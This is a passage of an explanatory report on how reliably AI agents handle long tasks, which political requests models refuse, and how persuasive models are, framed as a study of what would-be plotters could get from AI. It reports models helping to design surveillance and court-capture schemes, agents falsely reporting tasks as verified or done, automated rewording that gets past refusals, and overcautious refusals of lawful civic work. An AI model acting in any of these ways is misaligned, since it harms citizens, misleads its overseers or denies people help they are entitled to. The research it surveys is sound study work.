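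Adding agents to check the work similarly helps less when they make the same mistakes. Suppose three copies of an agent check its decisions, and each misses 20% of errors. All three will miss only 0.8% of errors if their misses are independent, but 20% if they have identical blind spots. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model strongly tended to fail together, so their failure rates can't be multiplied as if they were independent. Using models from different developers may help, but Rabanser and colleagues warn that these often share training data and therefore some of their mistakes. Agents that pass work to each other can also spread errors, such as when one invents a fact and the next accepts it.

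Copies of one model running an office are likely to make the same mistakes, whereas human clerks make different ones and may notice each other's. If the model misreads a certain kind of record, a leader who used it to identify opponents might wrongly target the same group of loyal supporters in every district. Opponents who discovered the failure could exploit it repeatedly until someone corrected it.

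## How errors accumulate over long tasks

An AI agent that gets almost every step right can still fail most long tasks. If a task has N steps that must all succeed, and the agent completes each step with probability p, it completes the whole task with probability p^N. An agent that gets 99% of steps right will complete 82% of 20-step tasks, while one that gets 95% right will complete only 36%.

Checking the work can change these figures a great deal. Suppose a checker catches and repairs nine errors in ten. The 95% agent then leaves an error in one step in 200, and its success rate over 20 steps rises from 36% to about 90%, which is better than the unchecked 99% agent. A checker that catches only half of the errors raises the success rate to 60%, and one that catches nine in ten but also spoils 1% of the correct steps raises it to 75%.

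These calculations assume that every step is equally hard, that an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another, and that any uncorrected error makes the task fail. Real tasks can violate all three assumptions. In an extreme case, an agent might average 95% per step because it misunderstands 5% of tasks from the start and gets every step of those wrong. It would then complete 95% of 20-step tasks. The formula also underestimates how often an agent succeeds if it notices and corrects its mistakes.

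Errors compound only across steps that depend on one another. An agent that decides 1,000 separate benefit claims with 99% accuracy makes about ten mistakes, and the other 990 decisions are unaffected. If the same agent carries out a plan with 1,000 dependent steps, it will almost certainly fail.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange the formula to show that an agent with success rate p on each step can complete ln(s)/ln(p) steps in a row with an overall success rate of s. At a 50% overall success rate, an agent that gets 99% of steps right can complete about 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right can complete about 693. The two agents would score almost the same on a test of single steps. Time horizons can therefore grow quickly while scores on short tests barely change.

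### Does the risk of failure change during a task?

METR's time-horizon data show whether an agent completed each task, but not at which step it went wrong. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) suggested a simple explanation for the pattern, which is that an agent that has not yet made a fatal error has roughly the same chance of making one in every minute that the task would take a person. This chance is called the hazard rate.

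The 50% horizon then works like a radioactive half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's data at the time, the 80% horizon was a quarter of the 50% horizon, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The constant-hazard curve seemed to fit METR's results about as well as METR's own curve, with one fewer parameter, though Ord had not yet compared them formally.

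Ord took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them can ruin the whole task, and that agents were bad at recovering from mistakes. People appeared to do better. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. A constant hazard rate would then predict success on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but people completed more than 20%.

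Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026 after seeing an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, called a Weibull curve:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here S(t) is the success rate on tasks that take a person time t, s sets the timescale, and k describes how the hazard rate changes as the task goes on. The rate is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Newer models had lower hazard rates overall, but k had hardly changed.

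A falling hazard rate would make agents easier to supervise. If an agent that has got through the first hour of a task is less likely to fail in the next, plotters could have somebody watch only the start of each task.

But the hazard rate can appear to fall even when it is constant within every task. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a 1% chance of a fatal error in each hour, and the other half are hard, with a 50% chance. About a quarter of all runs fail in the first hour. By the start of the sixth hour, nearly all the runs on hard tasks have already failed, so only about 2.6% of the remaining runs fail in that hour, a tenth of the initial rate.

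Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. In November 2026, Zhao proved that METR's kind of curve cannot rule it out, however precisely anyone measures the curve. If the 80% horizon is no more than a quarter of the 50% horizon, as in METR's measurements of Claude Mythos Preview, the curve is consistent with a constant hazard rate within every task, as long as some tasks are harder than others. It is also consistent with rates that rise within tasks. The proof follows in a few lines from established results in statistics, so it is unlikely to be overturned.

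### Zhao's repeated-run test

Repeated runs of the same task provide information that the curve lacks, because every run faces the same difficulty. Zhao therefore compares the chance that one run succeeds with the chance that two runs both succeed. Two runs carry twice the accumulated risk of one, and the test estimates how much longer a single run would have to be to match that risk.

If the hazard rate is constant, a run must be twice as long for its cumulative hazard to double. If the rate rises during the task, each extra minute adds more risk than the last, so the run can be less than twice as long. If the rate falls, the run must be more than twice as long. In the Weibull model, the factor is 2^(1/k), which is about 1.4 when k is 2 (a rising rate) and 4 when k is one half (a falling rate).

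Zhao applied the test to METR's published records of individual runs and found no model whose 95% interval clearly indicated a falling rate. In METR's older data, runs from different batches indicated a rising rate for all five of the strongest models. Results were less consistent in the newer data, where only five of the ten strongest models had enough runs in different batches, and three of those five showed a rise. When Zhao used only the tasks for which METR had measured human times, none of the ten clearly showed a rise.

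The test depends on several assumptions that Zhao acknowledges the data cannot verify:

- repeated runs of a task are independent, apart from sharing its difficulty;
- the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length;
- the number of times METR ran a task did not depend on its difficulty or results in a way that distorts the comparison;
- METR's type of curve correctly describes how success falls with task length;
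- a one-hour task is equivalent to the first hour of a longer one.

The last assumption matters most for interpreting the result. Without it, Zhao's findings could be explained by tasks getting harder for AI faster than they get longer for people, even if an agent is no more likely to fail late in a task than early on. Zhao suggests separating the two explanations by running agents repeatedly on shorter and longer versions of the same task. The paper is a preprint by a single author, who discloses that AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation and wrote the code, so the data analysis in particular needs independent confirmation. Nobody has yet shown that an agent is safer to leave unsupervised once it has made a good start.

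### From a 50% horizon to a 99% horizon

The choice of curve matters little near the 50% horizon but a lot at the success rates that unsupervised work requires. For an agent with a 50% horizon of exactly 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, as in METR's readings for Claude Mythos Preview, the 99% horizon under a constant hazard rate would be 16 hours × ln(0.99)/ln(0.5), or about 14 minutes. A logistic curve through both readings has a slope β of about 0.84, which gives a 99% horizon of 16 hours × 99^(−1/β), or about 4 minutes.

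Both figures are illustrations that extrapolate well beyond the data. METR reported the 50% horizon only as "at least 16 hours", and nobody has measured a 99% horizon. The constant-hazard figure uses only the 50% reading, which under that assumption would imply an 80% horizon of more than five hours. The logistic figure is very sensitive to the 80% reading. If the true 80% horizon were twice as long, which is within the range METR obtained from other reasonable curves, the figure would be about 41 minutes instead of 4.

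Ord reports an even wider gap between two curves that fit METR's data about equally well. The 99% horizon is a twentieth as long on Hamilton's Weibull curve as on the logistic curve. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". An office that wanted to hand its casework to AI agents would learn more from testing them on old files than from any of these curves.

### Experiments that score each step

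Researchers can directly observe whether agents become less accurate during a task by designing it so that every step has a known answer. Sinha and colleagues used a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of common words, each paired with a number. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most of the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns more than half the time.

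The models also became less accurate from turn to turn. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns to vary the share of wrong answers. When the record was entirely correct, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more errors the record contained, the more new errors the models made. Language models learn to produce likely continuations of a text, and another wrong total is a likely continuation of a series of wrong totals.

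Models that write out their reasoning before they answer largely avoided this problem. The Qwen3 models of this type were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Reasoning also let models do more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432, while even very large models that answered directly could add no more than about six. Models newer than these, which are from 2025, may well do better. But success at adding numbers is only a minimum requirement for long real-world tasks, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge.

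Agents did much worse when they had to discover each step as they went. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal 2026) tested nine models on following a chain of links, each visible only after the agent had inspected the one before. Seven of the nine always succeeded when the chain had two links, but none succeeded more than a third of the time when it had 16. Across this and three simpler tasks, the share of correct steps in long runs fell from 58% in the first third of the run to 44% in the last third, and agents seldom recovered from a mistake. Most of the models were small or old, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so these figures are weak evidence of how long a task current agents can complete.

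Mittal also tried shortening the record of earlier steps, a common way to save money, and found that agents' success then fell faster as tasks got longer. Sinha and colleagues found that removing the record helped models that answer directly. The results may differ because deleting the record helps when it removes earlier errors, but not when it removes information the agent still needs.

How much performance falls as tasks get longer also depends on the type of work. Khanal and colleagues also gave models partial credit for the parts of each task they completed. In software engineering, the average score fell from 0.90 on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 0.44 on those that take two hours or more. In document processing, such as merging records from several files or finding contradictions between policies, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Length was evidently not the main obstacle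 in document processing, since the agents lost about a quarter of the credit even on the shortest tasks. Of the work tested, document processing is the closest to office administration.

### Why agents don't recover

Agents often fail despite having information that could have prevented the failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The error that led to the failure typically occurred about a fifth of the way through the run. In 68 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on this evidence in only seven of those. In 19 cases, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. For example, one agent assigned to verify distances to gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

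Wang and colleagues also describe a run in a simulated software company, where an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of some files. The agent renamed the administrator's account it was using to "Alex Turner", then sent its question to someone else. It never realised that it had written to the wrong person, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. In a power grab, a message to the wrong officer could ruin the plot.

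Wang and colleagues judged that going back to an earlier point in the run would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the mistake was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would have repeated it. Some failures didn't come from an agent's decisions. In one group of 58 runs, a content filter run by the model's provider crashed the coordinating agent 26 times. In 25 of those cases, the surrounding software then produced a final answer that no agent had written.

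None of the agents' responses fully removed the original error, but the researchers studied only failed runs, which excluded any in which an agent caught its mistake and went on to succeed. Claude labeled the runs, and the researchers have not yet compared its labels with those of human reviewers following the same instructions. In the 88 runs where people had already marked the decisive mistake, Claude placed the origin of the error within one step of that mistake 59% of the time.

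### Splitting, voting and checking

Engineers can get very long error-free runs from unreliable models if they divide the work into small enough steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with a 20-disk version of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models that tried to write out a whole solution usually failed with more than five or six disks.

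Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and inexpensive model, and asked it for one move at a time. Each request contained only the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The software repeated the request until one answer had three more votes than any other. It discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, because these often meant the model's reasoning had gone wrong. The system completed the puzzle without an error.

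The mathematics of voting explains how this is possible. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong one. If the winner needs a lead of k votes, the right answer wins with probability:

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

A model that is right 99.9% of the time would make about 1,000 errors in a million steps. If it instead answers each step repeatedly until one answer leads by two votes, the chance of completing every step correctly is about 35%. With a lead of three, it is about 99.9%. The lead needed grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need only slightly more voting per step.

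Voting works this well only if it happens at every small step. Two long answers that each contain many decisions will rarely match exactly, so correct answers seldom collect enough votes. This may explain why Sinha and colleagues gained little from majority voting on their addition task, where each vote covered the result of many steps.

The puzzle was also unusually well suited to the method. The researchers supplied the strategy and knew in advance the one correct move for every position, so they could measure the model's error rate beforehand, choose the right number of votes and confirm that the result was perfect. They acknowledge that a short conventional program could also have solved the puzzle. Even here, a few moves had unusually high error rates for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting to settle. Errors shared between runs limit the value of voting, just as they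 limit the value of retries.

Voting lowers accuracy when a model is more likely to give a particular wrong answer than the right one. If it is right 40% of the time and makes the same mistake the other 60%, requiring one answer to lead by three votes reduces its accuracy to 23%. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, reports that self-correction does not reliably improve reasoning unless the model has outside evidence to check against, such as the result of running a program.

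Some of the work that plotters need done can be checked for errors. A clerk's decision can be compared with a written rule, and a login attempt either succeeds or fails. If agents could split this work into small steps and check each one, plotters would need fewer human reviewers. Meyerson and colleagues consider small steps a safety advantage, because each agent sees and controls very little and is easier to audit. But an agent that sees only one step of an unlawful order is also less likely to recognise what the order is for.

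Agents deciding which colonel to approach get no such evidence. They can vote on a name, but the vote shows only which name the model produces most often.

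## Which political requests AI models refuse

An AI model that can do a political task reliably may still refuse to do it. In 2026, several teams measured how often models refuse political requests. In most of these tests, researchers write a set of requests, send them to several models, and use another language model to classify each answer as help or refusal.

A high refusal rate can hurt plotters or help them, depending on which requests the model refuses. Refusing to design a system for tracking dissidents makes a power grab harder, but refusing to write a leaflet against the government makes it harder to resist one.

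### Requests for help with repression

In *The Dictatorship Eval* (2026), the political scientist Andrew Hall tested five leading models on 138 scenarios inspired by the methods of past authoritarian governments. They include requests for help with mass surveillance, disinformation, and finding and targeting a company's critics. Hall tried six levels of difficulty, from a plain request to one whose purpose appears only in the technical work around it. Language models scored each answer out of 5, and a score of at least 4 meant the tested model had refused or meaningfully resisted the harmful part.

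Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. Grok 4 complied with about half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. Grok, for example, designed a court reform that would look like modernisation but end judicial independence. DeepSeek produced a "Civic Responsibility Score" that rewarded citizens for sharing government content and punished them for joining unauthorised protests.

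The models complied somewhat more often when Hall used euphemisms. When a request unfolded over several turns of conversation, Claude and GPT-5.4 still resisted every time, but Grok resisted far less often and DeepSeek complied with every request.

The gap between models almost disappeared when a request looked like routine technical work and only the surrounding material revealed an authoritarian purpose. All five models complied almost every time, although Hall had made the purpose fairly obvious. In one case Claude raised a "significant concern" but did the work anyway.

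This last result probably matters most to plotters. Officials running a surveillance office don't describe their work as repression each time they want a small repair, so much of the monitoring and administrative work in a power grab would reach a model in this form. Hall had not yet compared the automated scores with human judgements, but a few scoring errors could not explain differences this large.

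Newer models may refuse more. Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax*, a commentary on Hall's test, reports that the test later covered 20 models, and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused 91% of requests while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused none. These figures are secondhand, and an overall percentage doesn't show whether Fable 5 does any better when only the surrounding work reveals a request's purpose.

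### Requests to take power from others

People also ask AI models for help with more ordinary ambitions, such as a promotion that would displace a superior. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones, on 576 requests of this broader kind. It also included 192 control requests, such as requests for dark fiction or an explanation of how a type of scam works, that shift nobody's power but that a cautious model might decline for other reasons.

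| Type of request | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|
| The user gains power and nobody loses any | 3.1% |
| Somebody else loses power and the user gains none | 14.5% |
| The user takes power from somebody else | 23.6% |
| Control: nobody's power changes | 20.3% |

All 24 models refused requests to take power more often than requests that only reduced someone else's power. The 23.6% refusal rate is also six percentage points higher than the first two rates combined, which suggests that the combination of one party's gain and another's loss makes models more likely to refuse.

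Models refused more often when more people would lose power. They refused 13.8% of requests to take power from an individual and 41.3% of requests to take it from a whole society. Refusals of the control requests did not rise in this way, so general caution about large groups doesn't explain the increase.

Even so, models helped with more than half of the requests to take power from a society. Martorell and colleagues call these requests "power grabbing", but they use the term much more broadly than for the illegitimate seizure of political power, so the result does not mean that models would help with half of all coups. In one example, a recent graduate asks how to be appointed the sole officer in charge of a national scholarly archive's licensing terms, a post that would replace a vote of all the contributors. A model could answer with advice on writing a good application.

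None of the requests specifies a method, and the researchers deliberately left out harmful or illegal means, so a model should not refuse all of them. Nobody has established what the right refusal rate is. The results are better evidence about what makes models cautious than about how much protection the models offer against a coup.

Much of that caution is general, since models that refused more requests of one type tended to refuse more of the others too. Average refusal rates, including the control requests, ranged from 1.3% for the most permissive model to 35.2% for the strictest. Models refused requests about government more often than average, though the control requests showed a similar tendency. Martorell and colleagues found no statistically clear difference in refusal rates between models from American and Chinese developers. The nationality of the user and of the person losing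 power made only a small difference, with average refusal rates for the American and Chinese sides differing by at most 1.7 percentage points.

Models also refused more often when the user claimed to be an AI agent. When the researchers rewrote the requests this way, the odds of refusal roughly doubled for all three types of power-shifting request and rose less for the control requests. The effect was strongest when the request was to take power from an individual. The gap was narrower for requests against a society because models already refused people so often.

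This could inconvenience plotters whose agents pass work to other models, but the effect would probably be smaller than the one measured, because the agent in the rewritten requests wants power for itself, whereas a plotter's agent would be asking on a person's behalf. An agent could also pose as a person, and Martorell and colleagues point out that a bias against AI agents gives them an incentive to do so.

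Models may refuse less often in everyday use than these figures suggest. Each request was a single message, so the results cover only a model's first answer, not what a user could get by persisting. The researchers also switched off the models' written reasoning, and in a preliminary check on eight models, turning it back on lowered refusal rates on average.

### Requests to persuade

A model that refuses to help with a crime may still follow an instruction to persuade someone else to commit it. Researchers at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI found this pattern in many leading models in August 2025. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on newer models. They instructed each model to persuade a user of a given position and recorded whether it tried.

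GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 hardly ever tried to comply with requests on topics that almost everyone considers harmful, such as mass murder and human trafficking. Gemini 3 Pro almost always did, although its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had tried only 35% of the time. The rate rose and fell across successive Gemini releases, with no overall trend towards refusal.

Political propaganda is seldom about topics as extreme as these. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15% to 20% of the time on conspiracy theories and on undermining human control, which is still an improvement on earlier models, which almost never refused. A story about a stolen election is much closer to a conspiracy theory than to an argument for mass murder, so plotters who wanted to spread one could expect help most of the time, even from the two stricter models.

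Small changes in how people use a model can also change what it refuses. Gemini 3 Pro tried to persuade on about 90% of the harmful topics when it used little reasoning, but on only about 25% when it used a lot. In Martorell and colleagues' preliminary check, by contrast, reasoning reduced refusals on average. The amount of reasoning made no difference to GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.5, which refused nearly everything either way.

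Kowal and colleagues measured only whether models tried to persuade. Separate experiments with human participants test whether such arguments change people's minds.

### Refusals that hinder citizens

Naunihal Singh argues that a minority can win a coup if members of the majority cannot find out how many others agree with them. Citizens who oppose a power grab face a similar problem, because each may be willing to protest only if many others will. They need to find each other and organise, and a model that refuses to help them do so favours whoever already controls the state.

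Chinese models often refuse to help with lawful, peaceful political activity when it concerns China. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used 72 requests for such help, each written in three versions that differed only in the names of two cities and the word for the government. One version was set in China, one in a foreign democracy and one in an invented place.

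Four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) refused 86.1% of the requests set in China, 24.0% of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those set in an invented place. Kimi, for example, explained how to organise a petition in a Canadian city, but refused the same request for Chinese cities and directed the user to official channels. Because only the setting changed, a general reluctance to discuss politics cannot explain the difference.

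Refusal rates also varied with the type of activity. Half of the requests asked for help organising other people, and the rest asked for help expressing an opinion. The table shows how often the Chinese models refused each type.

| | Expressing an opinion | Organising others |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the government | 23.6% | 53.7% |
| Opposes the government | 41.7% | 65.7% |

The models refused to organise government supporters more often than they refused to express opposition. This matches earlier research on Chinese censorship, which found that censors tolerate much criticism but suppress posts that might lead people to act together. Such refusals would hinder anyone outside the state who needed to mobilise the public, including a would-be ruler with a popular following. Leaders already in office have other ways to organise their supporters.

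American models showed a milder form of the same pattern. They refused 22.9% of the requests set in China and almost none of those set elsewhere.

An English-language test can also miss many of the cases where models don't help. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the models more often avoided the request without openly refusing, for instance by recommending official channels. If a test counted only explicit refusals, these answers would be recorded as help. They made up 23% of the political responses in Chinese and about 2% in English.

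Chinese regulation is a plausible cause. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes rules from 2023 that require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or undermines social stability. Services with a capacity for "social mobilization" must pass a security assessment before public release.

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. When they asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, while the other five refused less than 3%. The Chinese model that refused least dated from before the rules took effect. Some models gave false answers instead of refusing. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist. The gap between Chinese and other models was much smaller on less sensitive questions,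 which suggests that weaker technology is not the main reason. But both teams acknowledge that they observed only the models' behaviour and cannot prove that regulation caused it.

Western models also refuse to criticize some governments more often than others. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models from six companies to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments in ten places. Five of these places actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States).

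On average, the models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 59% and 16%, while Grok 4 Fast refused none about either. The Board sent its requests from Australia, mostly to servers in the United States, so the users most affected by the refusals may not live under the restrictive places' laws.

The models' explanations for refusing were unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined every request for a flyer against Mohammed bin Salman of Saudi Arabia, once on the grounds that it could not criticise any specific political leader, but it wrote all five flyers requested against Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy. Models refused requests about Taiwan unusually often even though it protects free speech, which was an exception to the general pattern.

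The models also refused flyers more often than poems. As in Liu and colleagues' experiment, they were more cautious about material that might bring people together. The Board tested only English prompts and cannot say whether training data, deliberate restrictions or something else produced the differences. Llama 4 Maverick stood out for refusing 30% of the requests about restrictive governments. If the secondhand report of Hall's later tests is right, the model refused none of the requests to help an authoritarian government.

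Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, tested more generally whether models can tell rules that deserve obedience from rules that don't. They used a language model to help write 1,290 cases in which a user asks for help evading a rule. In most cases, the rule is unjust, absurd or unfairly applied, it comes from an illegitimate authority, or the user has a good reason for an exception. In one case, a journalist wants to get around an authoritarian government's censorship. A smaller control group contains only fair rules from legitimate authorities.

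Across 18 model versions from seven families, the models failed to help in 75.4% of the cases where the user had good grounds to break the rule. They still failed to help in 59.6% of the cases that didn't call for information others might use dangerously. They helped 32.9% of the time when the authority was illegitimate and 4.2% when the rule was fair, so they distinguished between these cases to some extent.

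Grok 4 helped users evade 58% of the unjust or otherwise defective rules, the highest share of any model, but it also helped them evade a third of the fair ones, so greater willingness to help did not indicate better judgement. GPT-5.4 and its variants helped with about a tenth or less of the defective rules.

Pattison and colleagues count an answer as a refusal if it leaves the user unable to do what they asked for help with, even if it offers sympathy or legal alternatives. Martorell and colleagues count an answer as a refusal only if almost nothing in it advances the user's goal. Because the definitions differ, we can't compare the 75.4% with the 23.6% or conclude from them that models refuse the victims of bad rules three times as often as people who want power.

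### What refusal rates leave out

An answer graded as compliant may still be useless. A grader who reads a model's plan for weakening the courts can tell that the model tried to help, but not whether the plan would work against a judge who resisted it. A model that doesn't withhold its ability can still fail at long tasks, perform inconsistently and accumulate errors.

Refusals can be inconsistent too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote three of the five flyers that the Oversight Board requested against Japan's then prime minister and refused the other two. If a model refuses a request 90% of the time and each attempt is independent, a user who asks ten times has a 65% chance of getting help at least once. This makes refusal a weak barrier to a single piece of propaganda, although repeated attempts might attract the developer's attention.

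Refusals cause plotters more trouble when their plan needs the model to comply every time. If an office issues 1,000 orders and the model refuses 5% of them, people have to handle those 50, and those people learn what the office is doing.

Tests with plain requests also don't measure what a determined user could obtain by rephrasing. Liu and colleagues used an automated search to find rewordings of requests that models had refused. In preliminary results, the search obtained help with 74.5% of the requests that Chinese models had first refused in English. It succeeded much less often with Claude and Gemini. Across the models, how often a model first refused was essentially unrelated to how often rewording overcame its refusals.

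People with special access may not need to persuade the model. Hall notes that the head of an AI company who can change a model at will has power that tests of the public version would not reveal. Anthropic's constitution directs Claude to refuse illegitimate requests even from Anthropic, but the company controls the training that makes Claude follow the constitution. A few insiders could train another version without that instruction. Hall is also unsure whether to treat a government official as an ordinary user or as a very determined attacker.

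Open-weight models give outsiders some of this freedom. Liu and colleagues distinguish restrictions in a model's parameters from restrictions in the company's service, such as filters. People who run the model on their own computers avoid the service's restrictions. Their copy still has the restrictions in the parameters, but anyone with enough skill can weaken those by retraining it. Altered models are already in circulation, and the nine models in Pan and Xu's study included an "uncensored" version of Meta's Llama 2.

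None of these studies measured how often an altered model refuses to help with repression. Plotters may not need to alter one, since DeepSeek publishes its models' parameters and the unaltered V3.2 complied with most of Hall's direct requests. Refusals by the strictest commercial models therefore hinder plotters only to the extent that those models outperform the alternatives. The hindrance could be substantial for long or difficult tasks, but it is probably small for writing posts or sorting files.

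### Whether models should refuse governments

Some people think models should leave questions of legitimacy to political institutions. Hall sets out their case without fully endorsing it. A request to "streamline content moderation workflows" could come from an honest administrator or a censor, and the model usually can't tell which. If it refused everything that someone might misuse, it would be useless for most legitimate government work. Democracies already have elections, legislatures and courts to decide what officials may do, and a private company should not overrule them through its software.

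This disagreement became public in early 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, ruled out using its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, called this an attempt to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military."

The usual reply is that institutions can restrain a government only while they function. When an elected leader is dismantling the courts, the orders come from a lawful office, and the bodies that should judge them are under attack. Human officials who refuse such orders are sometimes the last obstacle, and replacing them with a model that always defers to the office would remove it.

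Pattison and colleagues' argument also supports this reply. They hold that a model makes a moral error when it refuses to help someone break a rule and has not considered whether the rule deserves obedience. If a model refuses to help a journalist evade censorship, the censor benefits, even if the model never considered the censor's authority. Deferring to institutions therefore also means taking a position on their legitimacy, and after a successful coup it would favour the new rulers.

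But the refusal studies also give reasons to distrust models' judgement. The same kind of training that makes a model refuse to help a dictator can also make it refuse to write a flyer against one. In China, where the state supervises AI companies closely, models refuse to help citizens organise. Elsewhere, developers largely decide what models refuse. If one model did the work of thousands of officials, its refusals would check the government, but the power to refuse would be concentrated in its developer, whose idea of legitimacy would replace the officials' separate consciences. Any mistake in that idea would be repeated in every office.

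As a middle course, Hall proposes that models first become able to recognise what their work is for, and that democratic, regulatory and contractual rules then determine when they act on it. Hall attributes the models' compliance with disguised requests to their inability to evaluate the systems they were working on. But in other studies, models recognised a relevant distinction and did not act on it. Three of the Chinese models correctly identified 95.2% of the requests to criticise the government as involving no mobilisation, yet the Chinese models refused many such requests in the main experiment. In Pattison and colleagues' cases, models considered whether the rule deserved to be obeyed 57.5% of the time and usually still declined to help. Better recognition might therefore change little unless developers also changed how models act on it.

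The Oversight Board recommends, as a more limited step, that companies publish the demands governments make about their models' output and tell users when a law, a company policy or government pressure has shaped an answer. This doesn't require agreement on when models should refuse, and citizens could at least find out who decided that a model should not help them.

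## Experiments on persuasion and simulated network attacks

A model that agrees to write propaganda or attack a network helps plotters only if it succeeds in changing minds or breaking in. Researchers have tested how well models persuade human volunteers and hack simulated networks. These experiments resemble political work more than METR's software tasks do, though the volunteers were paid and nobody was defending AISI's simulated networks.

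### Shifting opinions in conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on whether AI can change political opinions. The researchers recruited 76,977 UK adults, who each discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models for an average of nine minutes. The model argued for an assigned position, and participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers then compared the final ratings with those of a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

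A March 2025 version of GPT-4o raised average agreement by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 or Grok 3. Talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Plotters would not need the largest model or personal data on every voter. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect, and tailoring the arguments to each person added less than half a point. Small models gained more from a second model that picked the most persuasive of several possible replies. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

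Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change voters' views of candidates in real elections. Before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 citizens stated how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). The researchers then randomly assigned each of them a chatbot that supported one of the two. After about six minutes of chat, Trump supporters had moved almost four points towards Harris, and Harris supporters more than two points towards Trump, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Political advertising usually shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point, Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in their commentary on the research, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*.

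The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, where opponents of a candidate moved by up to 10 points. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* gives the samples as about 1,500 and 2,100 people. The largest shift was among 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs, perhaps because fewer of them had firm views on it.

Some participants also changed how they said they would vote. David Rand, a senior author of both studies, says in The Star's *Studies* (2025) that roughly one in 10 did so in Canada and Poland, and one in 25 in the United States. About a third of the effect on Americans' opinions lasted a month.

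### AI against expert persuaders

Plotters could also hire people to campaign for them, so it matters whether AI persuades better than a skilled human. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, funded the work and employs several of the researchers.

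In the first three of the four experiments, an AI or a human argued by text chat for one of ten positions on British policy. The researchers did not tell participants which they were talking to. Most of the human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how much each group shifted participants' average agreement with the position, compared with a chat about a non-political topic.

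| Human persuaders | Number | Average shift, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
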